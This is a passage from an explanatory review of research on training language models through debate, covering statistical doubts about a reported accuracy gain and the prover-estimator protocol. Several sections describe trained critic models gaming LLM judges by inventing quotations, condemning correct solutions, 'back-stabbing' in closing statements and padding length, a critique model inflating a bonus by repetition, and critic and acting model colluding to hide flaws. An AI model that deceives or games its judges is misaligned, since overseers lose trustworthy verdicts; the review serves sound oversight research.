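Some of the results don't fit this explanation. A run that was only slower should follow the same curve over more steps and peak at the same height, but accuracy with a critic peaked about 2 points higher. It also levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed roughly level. If the run with a critic was four times slower, the stretch from 40% to 100% would match the stretch from 10% to 25% of a judge-only run. Judge-only accuracy would have to be level over that stretch for slowness to explain the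 plateau, which seems unlikely because it peaks quickly and then falls.

Neither argument is decisive. A lower learning rate slows training down, but the smaller updates can also lead to a different and sometimes better result. The speed-up factor of four is a guess, because training algorithms often don't respond so simply to the learning rate.

The comparison between one critique and a critique with a rebuttal is better matched, because both involve two players. But it has a smaller version of the same problem, because only about a third of the batch goes to the original answers when there are three turns to train, compared with half when there are two.

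A judge-only run with the lower learning rate and half the batch, continued for as long as the runs with a critic, would directly test whether the critic causes the delay, but no such run appears in the main text or the appendices. The researchers did match conditions in the experiment with pairs of solutions, where they adjusted the number of votes so that both conditions used the same number of judgments. Until someone does the missing run, the study shows that the whole training recipe delays hacking, and the critic is probably, though not certainly, responsible for most of the delay.

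### How certain is the 2-point gain?

Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%. To get this figure, they found each run's best step on the validation problems, collected the answers from a short window of steps around it, and pooled the answers from all runs of the same kind. They then worked out which accuracies were plausible given the number of right answers in each pool.

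The calculation treats every answer as independent, but the model may answer the same problem several times, and it tends to get a hard problem wrong each time. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the probability too high. Judging by the widths of the published intervals, the judge-only pool had about 9,700 answers and the debate pool about 6,600. If repeated problems reduced the effective number of independent answers to 30% of those totals, the probability would fall to about 95%. At 10%, it would be about 83%.

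Choosing the best step and measuring its accuracy on the same answers creates another problem, which the paper doesn't discuss. The highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high, and the error grows with the number of measurements near the top. This tends to inflate the result more for a run that stays on a plateau than for one that peaks briefly, because a plateau gives more chances for a window to score high by chance. The debate windows were also noisier because they held fewer answers, about 1,600 per run compared with 3,200.

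For example, if a debate run has ten separate windows with the same true accuracy, the best of them will look about 1.6 points too high on average. If a judge-only run has only three such windows near its peak, its best will look about 0.7 points too high. Nearly a point of the 2.1-point gain would then come from how accuracy was measured. These window counts are invented, but they show that the size of the gain is less certain than the published probability suggests. The ceiling run also levels off, so its peak may be somewhat too high as well.

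The comparison also used only seven training runs. The three judge-only runs differed only in their random seed. Three of the four debate runs used different word limits for the critic, and the fourth used a different prompt. Kenton and colleagues justify pooling the debate runs by reporting that they behaved similarly and varied about as much as the judge-only runs. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one exact setting within the range they tried. But training runs also vary by chance, and pooling thousands of answers doesn't remove that variation. If there were no real difference between the methods, all four debate runs would still beat all three judge-only runs one time in 35.

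The 45% figure is even less certain because it depends on a ceiling from a single run. That run's interval is 0.7585 to about 0.787. With the other two peaks held fixed, the share of the gap recovered could range from about 34% to 66%.

None of this affects the broader pattern that judge-only accuracy falls after its peak while debate accuracy doesn't, because that pattern is visible across the whole curves and doesn't depend on a small difference between their highest points.

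### Would it hold elsewhere?

All the training used competition mathematics, where a short answer is either right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues point out that an LLM judge may be much worse at telling a sound argument from a merely persuasive one in tasks that depend on taste or judgement. Even in mathematics, they measured only the final answer, so a model that reached the right number through bad reasoning counted as correct. The judge and the acting model also came from the same family and had similar training. A much more capable model from a different family, with different training, might find weaknesses in the judge that the acting model did not.

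For tasks without reference answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring the results with a stronger judge that isn't used in training. This would require few resources, but Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b in this way, and the acting models still learned to fool it.

Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly because the problems are private and Google DeepMind has not published its training algorithm. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026, but two papers from that month respond to the study. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) credits the study with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary RLAIF. But it describes preventing players from exploiting the judge as an open problem, and tests panels of several judges as a possible solution.

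*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) supports the judge-only half of the result. It used open-weight models on GSM8K's school-level math problems and found that models trained with reinforcement learning easily exploit LLM judges given no worked examples. Because the models and problems are public, other researchers could use a similar setup to add a critic or to run the slower judge-only comparison missing from the Google DeepMind study.

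## How does the critic learn to game the judge?

An opposing critic earns 1 − *r*, so every vote against the answer pays the same, whether or not the answer deserved it.

As the acting model improves, the critic can earn less from honest criticism and more from getting the judge to reject right answers. If 75% of answers are right and the judge never errs, the critic earns 0.25 on average, and it can earn more only by getting right answers rejected. If 90% are right, honest criticism earns at most 0.10 on average. Judge-only training tends to produce false acceptances. Because an opposing critic gains from rejections and has the advantage of speaking last, we should expect it to shift the errors toward false rejections.

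Training can reinforce a bluff even if it rarely works. If the algorithm samples eight critiques of a right answer, seven might win no votes and earn 0, while the eighth wins one vote out of eight and earns 0.125. Only the eighth is above average. In the usual version of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of rewards in the group, its advantage is √7, or about 2.6. Its advantage would be the same if it had won all eight votes.

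The choice of reward can bias a critic even when there is no judge to mislead. In *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic advises a model, which then revises its answer. Two rewards based on the model's first and revised answers made the critic too conservative. Its advice turned fewer right answers into wrong ones but didn't correct enough wrong answers. A reward for correcting wrong answers made the critic more aggressive and more likely to make right answers wrong. The reward in debate training encourages aggression even more, because an opposing critic gains nothing by leaving a right answer alone.

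### Better answers, worse verdicts

Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau (2026), whose experiment Kenton and colleagues discuss alongside their own, saw the expected shift. They trained an open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, as both acting model and critic on competition problems from the two hardest of the five levels in MATH, a public dataset. One judge was Llama 3.1 8B, which is weaker than the acting model and critic, and the other was the Qwen model from which both were trained.

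In the two-turn version, the acting model proposed a solution, the critic replied and the judge decided. The four-turn version added a rebuttal by the acting model and a closing statement by the critic, so the critic had the last word in both. For comparison, Wells and colleagues also trained the acting model with RLVR and with consultancy, where the judge saw only the acting model's arguments. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 questions. They estimated that a 100-step run cost about $250.

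Accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate ended between consultancy and the RLVR ceiling, as the researchers had predicted. With the Qwen judge, the runs were hard to tell apart. Its verdicts were almost perfect at the start of training, so a critic could add little.

Meanwhile, in the four-turn run with the Llama judge, the accuracy of the verdicts fell steeply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more right answers. The same happened with the Qwen judge, but more gradually and to a lesser extent.

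The transcripts show that the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, often calling it incomplete or saying that it fell short of a full proof. MATH problems generally ask for an answer, not a proof, so the critic could make this complaint about almost any solution without finding an error in it. Wells and colleagues call this a spurious critique.

In the four-turn debates, the critic also learned a "back-stab". It first agreed that the solution looked correct, then called it incorrect in its closing statement. This probably worked because the acting model had nothing to rebut in its one reply and could not respond after the closing statement.

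Wells and colleagues blame the rules more than the particular models, because the rules give the critic no incentive to be honest and let it speak last. They expect other models and problems to produce similar behaviour under the same rules, but they also wonder whether the wording of the judge's three possible verdicts contributed.

The researchers are cautious about the gain in accuracy. The published curves come from one random seed, though their other experiments gave similar results. They worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, which may have given debate an advantage. They had not yet compared the trained critic with a frozen one, or tested the effect of a note in the players' prompts encouraging them to seek the truth. They therefore present the runs as an illustration and don't claim that debate beats other methods. These weaknesses matter less for the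 false rejections, which appeared with both judges and can be seen directly in the transcripts.

### Why did Google DeepMind get a different result?

Both studies found that training with a critic improved the acting model's answers, but they disagree about the judge.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | MATH, which the starting model could mostly solve | Harder private set, of which it solved under 67% |
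| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Length limit for a critique | 768 tokens | 50 to 150 words |
| Critiques compared in training | Critiques of different answers to one question | Critiques of the same answer |
| Judge's verdicts | Many more false rejections | MCC steady for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems before training, and it could judge solutions to them well. They think this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens.

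Easy problems could well encourage the critic to make false accusations. When nearly every answer is right, the critic has few real mistakes to practise on, and nearly all the reward it could still gain comes from misleading the judge.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the Google DeepMind critic also hacked the judge on the harder problems when it had no length limit. A limit of 768 tokens leaves room for several hundred words, far more than the critic was allowed in the successful runs.

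How the algorithm groups critiques may also matter. Wells and colleagues compared the critic's rewards across eight separate debates on a question, each with its own answer. A critic that happened to face a wrong answer could therefore earn an above-average reward for a poor critique. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time.

### The tactics of Google DeepMind's critic

In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for longer text. It wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. According to their blog post, answer accuracy collapsed in these runs.

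Under a word limit, the critic relied on two main tactics. The first was to point out skipped steps or unjustified claims in the solution, which persuaded the judge. These objections were often accurate, but a solution can skip a step and still reach the right answer, so an accurate objection can cause a false rejection.

The second tactic was to question the wording of the problem, for example by asking whether it meant real or complex numbers. This sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. A few votes can still be enough for training to reinforce a tactic, as in the example of the eight critiques.

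With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language. It sometimes dominated the game, although the acting model's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues also describe critiques in capital letters telling the judge that it must reject the solution because of a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

The reward gradually overrode the "Honest Broker" instruction. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did. It ended up behaving the same way when it was instead prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution and never suggest that the solution was correct.

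The bluffs that worked on the weakened judge were often crude. The critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the acting model had misread the problem. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. The made-up quotations should have been easy to catch, because the judge had the solution and could check them against it without doing any mathematics.

The standard judge could sometimes see through a bluff. One problem asks for every *x* that makes log<sub>2</sub> *x*, 1 + log<sub>4</sub> *x* and log<sub>8</sub> 4*x* consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed ratio. If *y* stands for log<sub>2</sub> *x*, the terms become *y*, 1 + *y*/2 and (2 + *y*)/3. The square of the middle term must equal the product of the other two, which simplifies to

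$$y^2 - 4y - 12 = 0$$

This gives *y* = 6 or *y* = −2, so *x* is 64 or 1/4. The acting model found both values. It also checked *x* = 1 separately, because the first term is then 0 and the usual argument about ratios doesn't apply.

The critic claimed to have found a "single, outcome-changing error". It said the acting model had contradicted itself by treating a first term of 0 as a special case while using the same equation throughout, and so hadn't proved that there were no other solutions. But it named no other solution and didn't say that either value was wrong.

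The judge checked the special case itself, found that at *x* = 1 the terms are 0, 1 and 2/3, which no ratio can produce because none turns 0 into 1, and passed the answer. The critic had missed the one debatable point. At *x* = 1/4 the terms are −2, 0 and 0, and some textbooks don't count a sequence with a ratio of 0 as geometric.

### When do false accusations stop the acting model from learning?

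Accuracy kept rising in Wells and colleagues' runs while the judge rejected more and more right answers, but it collapsed in Google DeepMind's runs without a word limit. The earlier example with four answers helps explain how a misleading critic can lead to such different results. The table starts from the scores after useful critiques, changes them in three ways and gives each answer's advantage in brackets:

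| Answer | Useful critiques | Every score halved | Critic wins every vote | Right answers lose four more votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.625 (+0.22) | 0.31 (+0.11) | 0 (0) | 0.125 (−0.03) |
| B (right) | 0.625 (+0.22) | 0.31 (+0.11) | 0 (0) | 0.125 (−0.03) |
| C (wrong, persuasive) | 0.25 (−0.16) | 0.125 (−0.08) | 0 (0) | 0.25 (+0.09) |
| D (wrong) | 0.125 (−0.28) | 0.06 (−0.14) | 0 (0) | 0.125 (−0.03) |

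Halving every score leaves the right answers above average and the wrong ones below. The advantages are half as large, or unchanged if the algorithm divides by the spread of the rewards. If the critic wins every vote, all the answers score the same and the model has nothing to learn from. In the last column, each right answer loses four more votes to false accusations, while the wrong answers lose none. C, a wrong answer, now has the highest score, so training reinforces it.

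The same point holds for any number of answers. Let *q* be the share of right answers to a question, *p*<sub>R</sub> their average score and *p*<sub>W</sub> the average score of the wrong ones. The overall average is *q* *p*<sub>R</sub> + (1 − *q*) *p*<sub>W</sub>, so the average advantage of a right answer is

$$\bar{A}_{\text{right}} = (1-q)\,(p_R - p_W)$$

The second bracket is Youden's *J*, calculated for the answers to one question. It matters whether right answers still score higher than wrong ones, however low both scores are.

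A judge that is wrong most of the time can still help train the acting model. Suppose 90% of answers are right, and a hostile critic gets the judge to reject 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. Only 27.5% of the judge's verdicts are correct, but right answers score 0.20 on average and wrong ones 0.05, so training still favours right answers. This may explain why accuracy kept rising for Wells and colleagues, provided that their judge continued to reject wrong answers more often than right ones.

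Learning from the hostile critic's judge would be slow, because the votes are noisy and the difference between the two scores is small. Detecting that difference would take roughly 30 times as many votes as detecting the difference equally reliably with a judge that passes 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

When all the answers to a question are right, false accusations make the scores depend only on how well each answer withstands the attack. Training then reinforces the answers that do best. The acting model might learn to justify its steps more carefully or just to sound more defensive, and neither study measured which.

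None of this fully explains why accuracy collapsed in Google DeepMind's runs without a word limit. If the critic had simply won every vote, accuracy should have stalled instead of falling. The few votes the acting model still won may have gone disproportionately to wrong answers, as in the last column of the table. Or training the critic may have damaged the acting model, since they share weights. Kenton and colleagues don't say which happened.

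### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues accept that the critic may lie, because developers keep only the acting model's first answer. Wells and colleagues likewise suggest that a developer who only wants good answers might accept worse verdicts.

The accuracy results partly support this view. For example, when Kenton and colleagues tested a critic told to mislead, the acting model's peak accuracy barely fell.

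The view is less convincing for subtle errors, where a critic should help most. If the critic wins as many votes by writing in capital letters as by giving a counterexample, training gives it no reason to look for a counterexample. A judge that can't find a subtle error by itself then has no more reason to reject the wrong answer than the right one. Overall accuracy could stay high while the acting model kept making subtle errors.

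This might be one reason both players stopped improving early in the Google DeepMind runs. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the critic's hacking "does not necessarily inspire confidence". They worry that the restrictions they used to control the hacking may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle flaws.

Another concern is that the critic shares its weights with the model that answers users, so that model has also learned to make up quotations. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will keep training from rewarding cheating, but when a critic's false accusation succeeds, training rewards cheating. Using different prompts for the two roles may keep the critic's behavior out of the answers to users, but the experiments didn't test whether the model became less honest in other situations.

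A critic's dishonesty is also a problem if developers want to use it after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could monitor a model by first training it for debate, then sometimes running the whole debate to catch bad behaviour. A critic that condemns everything would be of little use for this, because its objections wouldn't distinguish bad behaviour from good.

This kind of hacking is easier to notice than hacking by the acting model, because it lowers the acting model's reward instead of raising it, and a developer can see the drop without an answer key. But the reward can also drop because an honest critic has become better at finding mistakes, so the developer would still have to read some of the critiques.

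### Gaming the reward without an opponent

Critics can also game rewards that don't depend on defeating an answer. CriticGPT invented bugs even though it learned from human ratings of its critiques. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that read two answers to the same prompt, write a critique of them and pick the better one. These models exploited a more elaborate reward for writing critiques.

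Such models usually earn a reward for picking the answer that people preferred. With only two options, a model can easily make the right choice for a bad reason. In a test on answers that people had also critiqued, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a flawed critique. Wang and colleagues therefore added a bonus for making the same points as a human critique, using a second language model to compare the two.

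The reward was at first based on recall, the share of the human's points that also appear in the model's critique. The model learned to write far too many criticisms, because each extra one might match a human's point and none reduced the reward. The training reward rose, but benchmark performance fell.

The researchers then switched to F<sub>1</sub>, which also takes account of precision, the share of the model's points that match the human's:

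$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If a person makes two points, a critique with 20 points that includes both has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1, so its F<sub>1</sub> is 0.18. The model got the bonus only if its critique's F<sub>1</sub> was above 0.5 and it had picked the right answer.

This worked at first, but in longer training runs the critiques became extremely long and the bonus rose, while the model picked the right answer less often. It had learned to repeat the same criticism over and over. Wang and colleagues don't explain why this raised the score, but repeated points may have counted as separate matches. If a critique makes one matching point and two others, its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1/2 and its F<sub>1</sub> is 0.40. If it repeats the matching point so that it counts five times, its precision rises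 to 5/7 and its F<sub>1</sub> to 0.59, which is enough for the bonus.

The researchers responded by telling the comparison model to check for repeated arguments first. They describe both kinds of hacking briefly and give no figures for how much performance fell.

Their earlier check of the measures would not have revealed the problem with recall. They had tested the measures on 49 critiques that they had labelled as sound or flawed. A version of recall was the most accurate measure they tried, with 46 correct, and the best version of F<sub>1</sub> had 45. Those critiques came from models that had not yet trained on the measure, so none had learned to exploit it.

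## Can the acting model get a wrong answer past the critic?

The simplest reason a critic might miss a flaw is that it makes the same mistake as the acting model. Wrong answers that the critic misses then receive higher rewards than those it catches, so training makes them more common, even if the acting model has no intent to deceive.

### Shared blind spots

Language models tend to fail on the same questions, partly because some questions are hard for every model. Models that learned from similar text can also pick up the same misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for shared misconceptions by counting how often two models that both missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option. The two agreed substantially more often if they were both accurate models, came from the same developer or used the same base architecture. So as models improve,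 their remaining mistakes seem to become more alike.

To see what this could mean for a critic, suppose that it and the acting model each fail on a share *p* of questions, and that the correlation between their failures is *c*. Of the questions the acting model gets wrong, the critic would then fail on a share of

$$p + c\,(1-p)$$

*Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of 17 models that answer questions about images, found an average correlation of 0.67 between the errors of models from the same family and 0.53 between those of models from different families. If the acting model and the critic each fail on 20% of questions, a critic with independent errors would fail on 20% of the questions the acting model gets wrong. With the correlations from *Hidden Clones*, that share would be 62% for a critic from another family and 74% for one from the same family. These figures are probably too pessimistic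 for debate, because a critic can sometimes refute an answer to a problem it couldn't have solved.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that models from the same family did not make distinguishably more similar errors than other models. The 15 small models it tested made rough numerical estimates, and their errors had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of extreme questions.

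*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) provides more direct evidence, because it tested models as checkers of their own and each other's solutions. The checkers were more likely to accept a wrong solution if it was their own or came from a model in the same family. Even across families, a checker accepted more wrong answers the more the other model's solutions resembled its own. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own work and most from checks by a model from another family.

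Kenton and colleagues used one set of weights for both players. This may be less of a handicap than it looks, because a model's failure to correct its own errors depends partly on whose text it appears to be reading. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handled the same kinds of errors in their own output and in text from someone else. On average, they failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in the other text. Inserting a word that signals a correction reduced this rate by 89.3%, so the models had the necessary knowledge. In debate training, the critic reads the solution as an opponent's work, which should avoid much of this problem.

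The harder cases are errors that a model can't detect in anyone's text. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) tested how well models find mistakes in step-by-step reasoning about audio recordings. Most models, including some of the strongest critics, did worse on their own reasoning than on that of other models.

Still, a critic doesn't have to share all of the acting model's blind spots. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the reference answers to train a critic to classify Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions as right or wrong, and it did this reasonably well on new problems. The critic could therefore learn to recognise many of the errors, but ordinary debate training has no reference answers to bring this ability out.

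A critic that misses an error can also do more harm than one that stays silent. The weakest reviewer in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) often restated a solution in polished language and declared it correct without checking it. A critic whose reward is 1 − *r* has no incentive to do this.

Using a critic or judge from another model family may not prevent hacking. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* confirms an earlier finding that the errors an acting model learns to get past one judge also fool judges from other families. Adding overseers also helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges, and calculated that the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

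### Errors that nobody can locate

A critic may also be sure that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Suppose the acting model claims that 91 is prime and supports this with four smaller claims: that 91 has no factor from 2 to 3, none from 4 to 5, none from 6 to 7 and none from 8 to 9. If all four were true, 91 would be prime, because every composite number below 100 has a factor from 2 to 9.

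A standard test shows, without finding a factor, that the conclusion is false. If 91 were prime, dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 64. One of the four claims must therefore be false, but the test doesn't show which.

A few divisions are enough to find a factor of 91. No known method can factor the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, although a similar test still quickly shows that a factor exists. The acting model can keep dividing the range into smaller parts, and a critic that has to guess which part to challenge will almost always challenge a true claim. With ten parts per round and six rounds, the critic would reach the false claim in one debate out of a million.

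This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in 2020 after finding it in debates between people. It doesn't arise in the prime-counting game of Irving and colleagues, because they assume the players have unlimited computing power and so can always tell which half contains the error.

In the primes example, the critic could show the judge the remainder test, but many arguments have no such shortcut. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a program with all its logic in one giant function. It probably has bugs, but the reviewer and even the author may not know where they are. The critic can say only that there is probably a mistake somewhere, which it could also say about a correct program of the same size. The judge will therefore reject honest work if it accepts this objection and let bad work through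 if it ignores it.

### A critic that gives probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a game in which the critic doesn't have to find the error. The acting model is the prover, which breaks its argument into smaller claims. The critic is the estimator, which only states how likely each claim is to be true. In the version of July 2026, which corrects a mistake in the original main theorem, the game works as follows:

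1. The acting model answers a yes-or-no question. The critic states how likely each answer is, and the acting model earns a small reward in proportion to the probability given to its own answer.
2. The acting model says whether the critic's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. It then splits that claim into a few subclaims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
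4. The protocol draws true or false for each subclaim from these probabilities and checks whether the current claim would hold. It compares the result with the critic's earlier probability and rewards the acting model if it named the direction of the error correctly.
5. The acting model picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly, and the same scoring applies.

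The acting model's reward in each round is

$$r^k\, s\,(m - p)$$

Here *k* is the number of rounds left, *p* is the critic's probability for the current claim, and *m* is 1 if the claim holds and 0 otherwise. The acting model's call, *s*, is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number *r* is below 1, so later rounds count for more. The critic loses whatever the acting model gains in these rounds.

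Suppose the acting model supports its main claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the main claim to hold. Both players know that exactly one subclaim is false, but neither knows which. The critic gives the main claim a probability of 0 and each subclaim a probability of 0.9. If the acting model picks a subclaim and says that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. On average it gains nothing, so the critic has defeated the argument without locating the error.

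### What the guarantee assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest acting model can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, where *d* is the depth of the debate. If only a share *a* of the model's answers is right, a good enough critic can limit its average reward to about *a*/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, so the model gets the most reward by answering correctly.

The number ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. If the critic's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the main claim is off by at most ρ × ε. For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10 because the errors can add up, so a critic that is off by only 0.1 on each subclaim could completely deny a true main claim. The rewards therefore have to grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that catching the small errors later makes up for the loss.

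Arguments from many separate pieces of evidence are more stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, the claim that most studies found it effective has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are. With three rounds per debate, getting a useful training signal then takes on the order of 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 debates. With a ρ of 10, it takes on the order of 1,000, which is no better than with a critic that picks among ten subclaims at random.

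The critic can defeat a correct argument that is less stable than the rules require, so some true answers lose, but the guarantee against false answers still holds. The stability requirement is a serious restriction for mathematics, where a proof usually depends on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write such proofs in Lean, where a program can check them, and use the new game for claims that rest on looser evidence.

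The guarantee also requires the honest acting model to know the correct answer to every subclaim in its argument, and the human to judge the final claim correctly. The critic must respond almost perfectly to the acting model's current strategy, so the researchers recommend updating the critic several times for each update of the acting model. The proof shows that a suitable critic exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers and can't be run in practice. The bound on the critic's size also contains a factor of 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

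In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving adds that the critic must have the knowledge the acting model has. A stronger or very different acting model could produce arguments that the critic can't defend against. This requirement conflicts with the usual remedy for shared blind spots, which is to use a critic from another model family. Such a critic is less likely to repeat the acting model's mistakes but also less likely to share its knowledge.

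Barnes praised the theory in the same comments but doubted that it solves the original examples. A protocol can always stay safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but she had posed the problem as distinguishing honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that their result doesn't settle whether most real questions have stable arguments.

### An attempt to train the two players

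In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models in this game. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split the claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose one to pursue. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 replaced the human judge, with a majority vote over several checks.

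Both players started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, but had separate weights. The estimator's reward for a subclaim was

$$-(y-p)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if the judge called the subclaim true and 0 if not, and *p* is the estimator's probability. This differs from the original game, in which the estimator simply loses what the prover gains. The prover earned more for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for arguments that led to correct answers. The estimator was updated in each of up to 100 rounds of training and the prover in every fifth, which gave the prover only about 20 updates.

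Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs stayed close to the starting model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave every one a probability near 50%.

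Guan and Hou attribute this to incoherent subclaims, which made the judge's labels unreliable. The unreliable labels kept the estimator from improving, so the prover's reward depended too little on what it did. They conclude that reinforcement learning won't necessarily find the behaviour that the incentives favour in theory, and they regard the problem as structural rather than a matter of scale.

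The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates, noisy rewards and no direct training in how to split a claim among its limitations, and any of these could have prevented learning. They write in the abstract that the players learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned much. They also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the protocol's defence against obfuscation remains untested.

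### Could the two players cooperate?

Both kinds of debate assume that the critic is trying to win. If the acting model and the critic both favoured a wrong answer, the critic could leave the flaw out of its critique. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that models that are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude in this way to fool the judge.

Opposed rewards are meant to keep the acting model and the critic from learning to collude. A critique that exposes a flaw gets more reward than one that misses it, so a critic that starts out attacking wrong answers loses reward as it lets more of them pass. Kenton and colleagues therefore want to start from models that don't collude and train them in a way that "locally precludes collusion".

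If every critique sampled at the start of training ignores the answer's flaw and the judge passes the answer each time, all the critiques earn 0 and training changes nothing. Opposed rewards can therefore break up collusion only if the critic sometimes points out the flaw by chance. When the two roles share weights, their rewards always add up to 1, apart from penalties, so the model as a whole gains nothing when either side wins. The protection then depends entirely on comparing different critiques of the same answer.

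In the closest experiment so far, Kenton and colleagues prompted both the acting model and the critic to mislead. At first, the critic often accepted plainly faulty mathematics as correct, but once the acting model stopped following its instructions, the critic had fewer wrong answers to defend. The researchers leave to future work the case of a model that learned to deceive in earlier training. As critic, such a model might accept a lower reward if letting a wrong answer through served an aim it had already acquired.

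## Which changes make the critic more reliable, and what do they cost?

Limiting how much the critic can write has the most direct evidence, because Google DeepMind's successful runs did this. Other remedies change what the critic is rewarded for, or settle disputes with something other than the judge's opinion. Researchers have tested only some of these.

### Limiting the length of a critique

Kenton and colleagues stated the word limit in the critic's prompt and reduced a critique's reward in proportion to the number of words over the limit. They applied the same rule to rebuttals, but not to the acting model's solution.

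Such a penalty works only if it is larger than the reward the extra words gain. With eight votes, each vote the critic wins adds 0.125 to its reward. If the penalty were 0.001 per excess word, a critique 100 words over the limit would lose 0.1, so the critic's reward would still rise if the extra length won one more vote. At 0.002 per word, the critique would lose 0.2, and the extra length would have to win two more votes.

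Without a word limit, the critic soon dominated the game. With limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, training stayed stable and the runs reached similar peak accuracy, so a tighter limit had no measurable downside within that range. Kenton and colleagues are concerned about flaws that take longer to explain. The critique that exposed the false minimum in the problem about *x*, *y* and *z* took about 70 words, and a counterexample such as "5, 9, 2" takes far fewer, but an objection that depends on several steps far apart in a long proof might not fit.

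Kenton and colleagues tested no critique limit above 150 words, so the length at which critics start to dominate is unknown. They hope that stronger judges or better rules will eventually allow longer critiques.

A word limit also leaves the critic's incentives as they were, so the critic still bluffed when bluffing worked.

### Two proposals for changing the rules

After their critic condemned every solution, Wells and colleagues suggested two changes. The first was to penalize the critic heavily whenever the acting model can show that a critique is spurious. The second was to have both players write their closing statements at the same time, so that the critic no longer has the last word. They presented both as ideas to try, and were unsure whether such patches would make the game robust or subtler failures would keep appearing.

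A penalty for spurious critiques requires a way to identify them. The acting model can't do this, because it would gain by labeling every critique spurious. If the judge does it, the penalty depends on the same model that accepted the critique. The penalty would help most where a false accusation is easy to expose once flagged, as with an invented quotation.

Having both players write their closing statements at the same time would remove only part of the critic's advantage. In the "back-stab", the critic saved its attack for its closing statement, so the acting model would still not see the attack before writing its own. Requiring the critic to commit to a verdict in its first turn would address this more directly. Irving and colleagues found that a similar commitment helped the honest player in their game with images.

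In Google DeepMind's runs, a rebuttal to the critic helped a weakened judge but not the standard one. This is the closest test of not letting the critic speak last.

### Rewarding the critic for the right verdict

A more basic change is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the correct verdict, instead of when the judge rejects the answer. The critic then receives *r*, the share of votes for the answer, when the answer is right, and 1 − *r* when it is wrong. In the earlier example, where a false accusation takes four votes away from a right answer, the critic's reward would fall from 0.75 to 0.25 instead of rising from 0.25 to 0.75.

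Kenton and colleagues tried this in a side experiment that used the reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the solutions and stayed frozen, so only the critic learned. They trained it in two ways:

- **Classifying:** the critic itself said whether the solution was right, and earned its reward for being correct.
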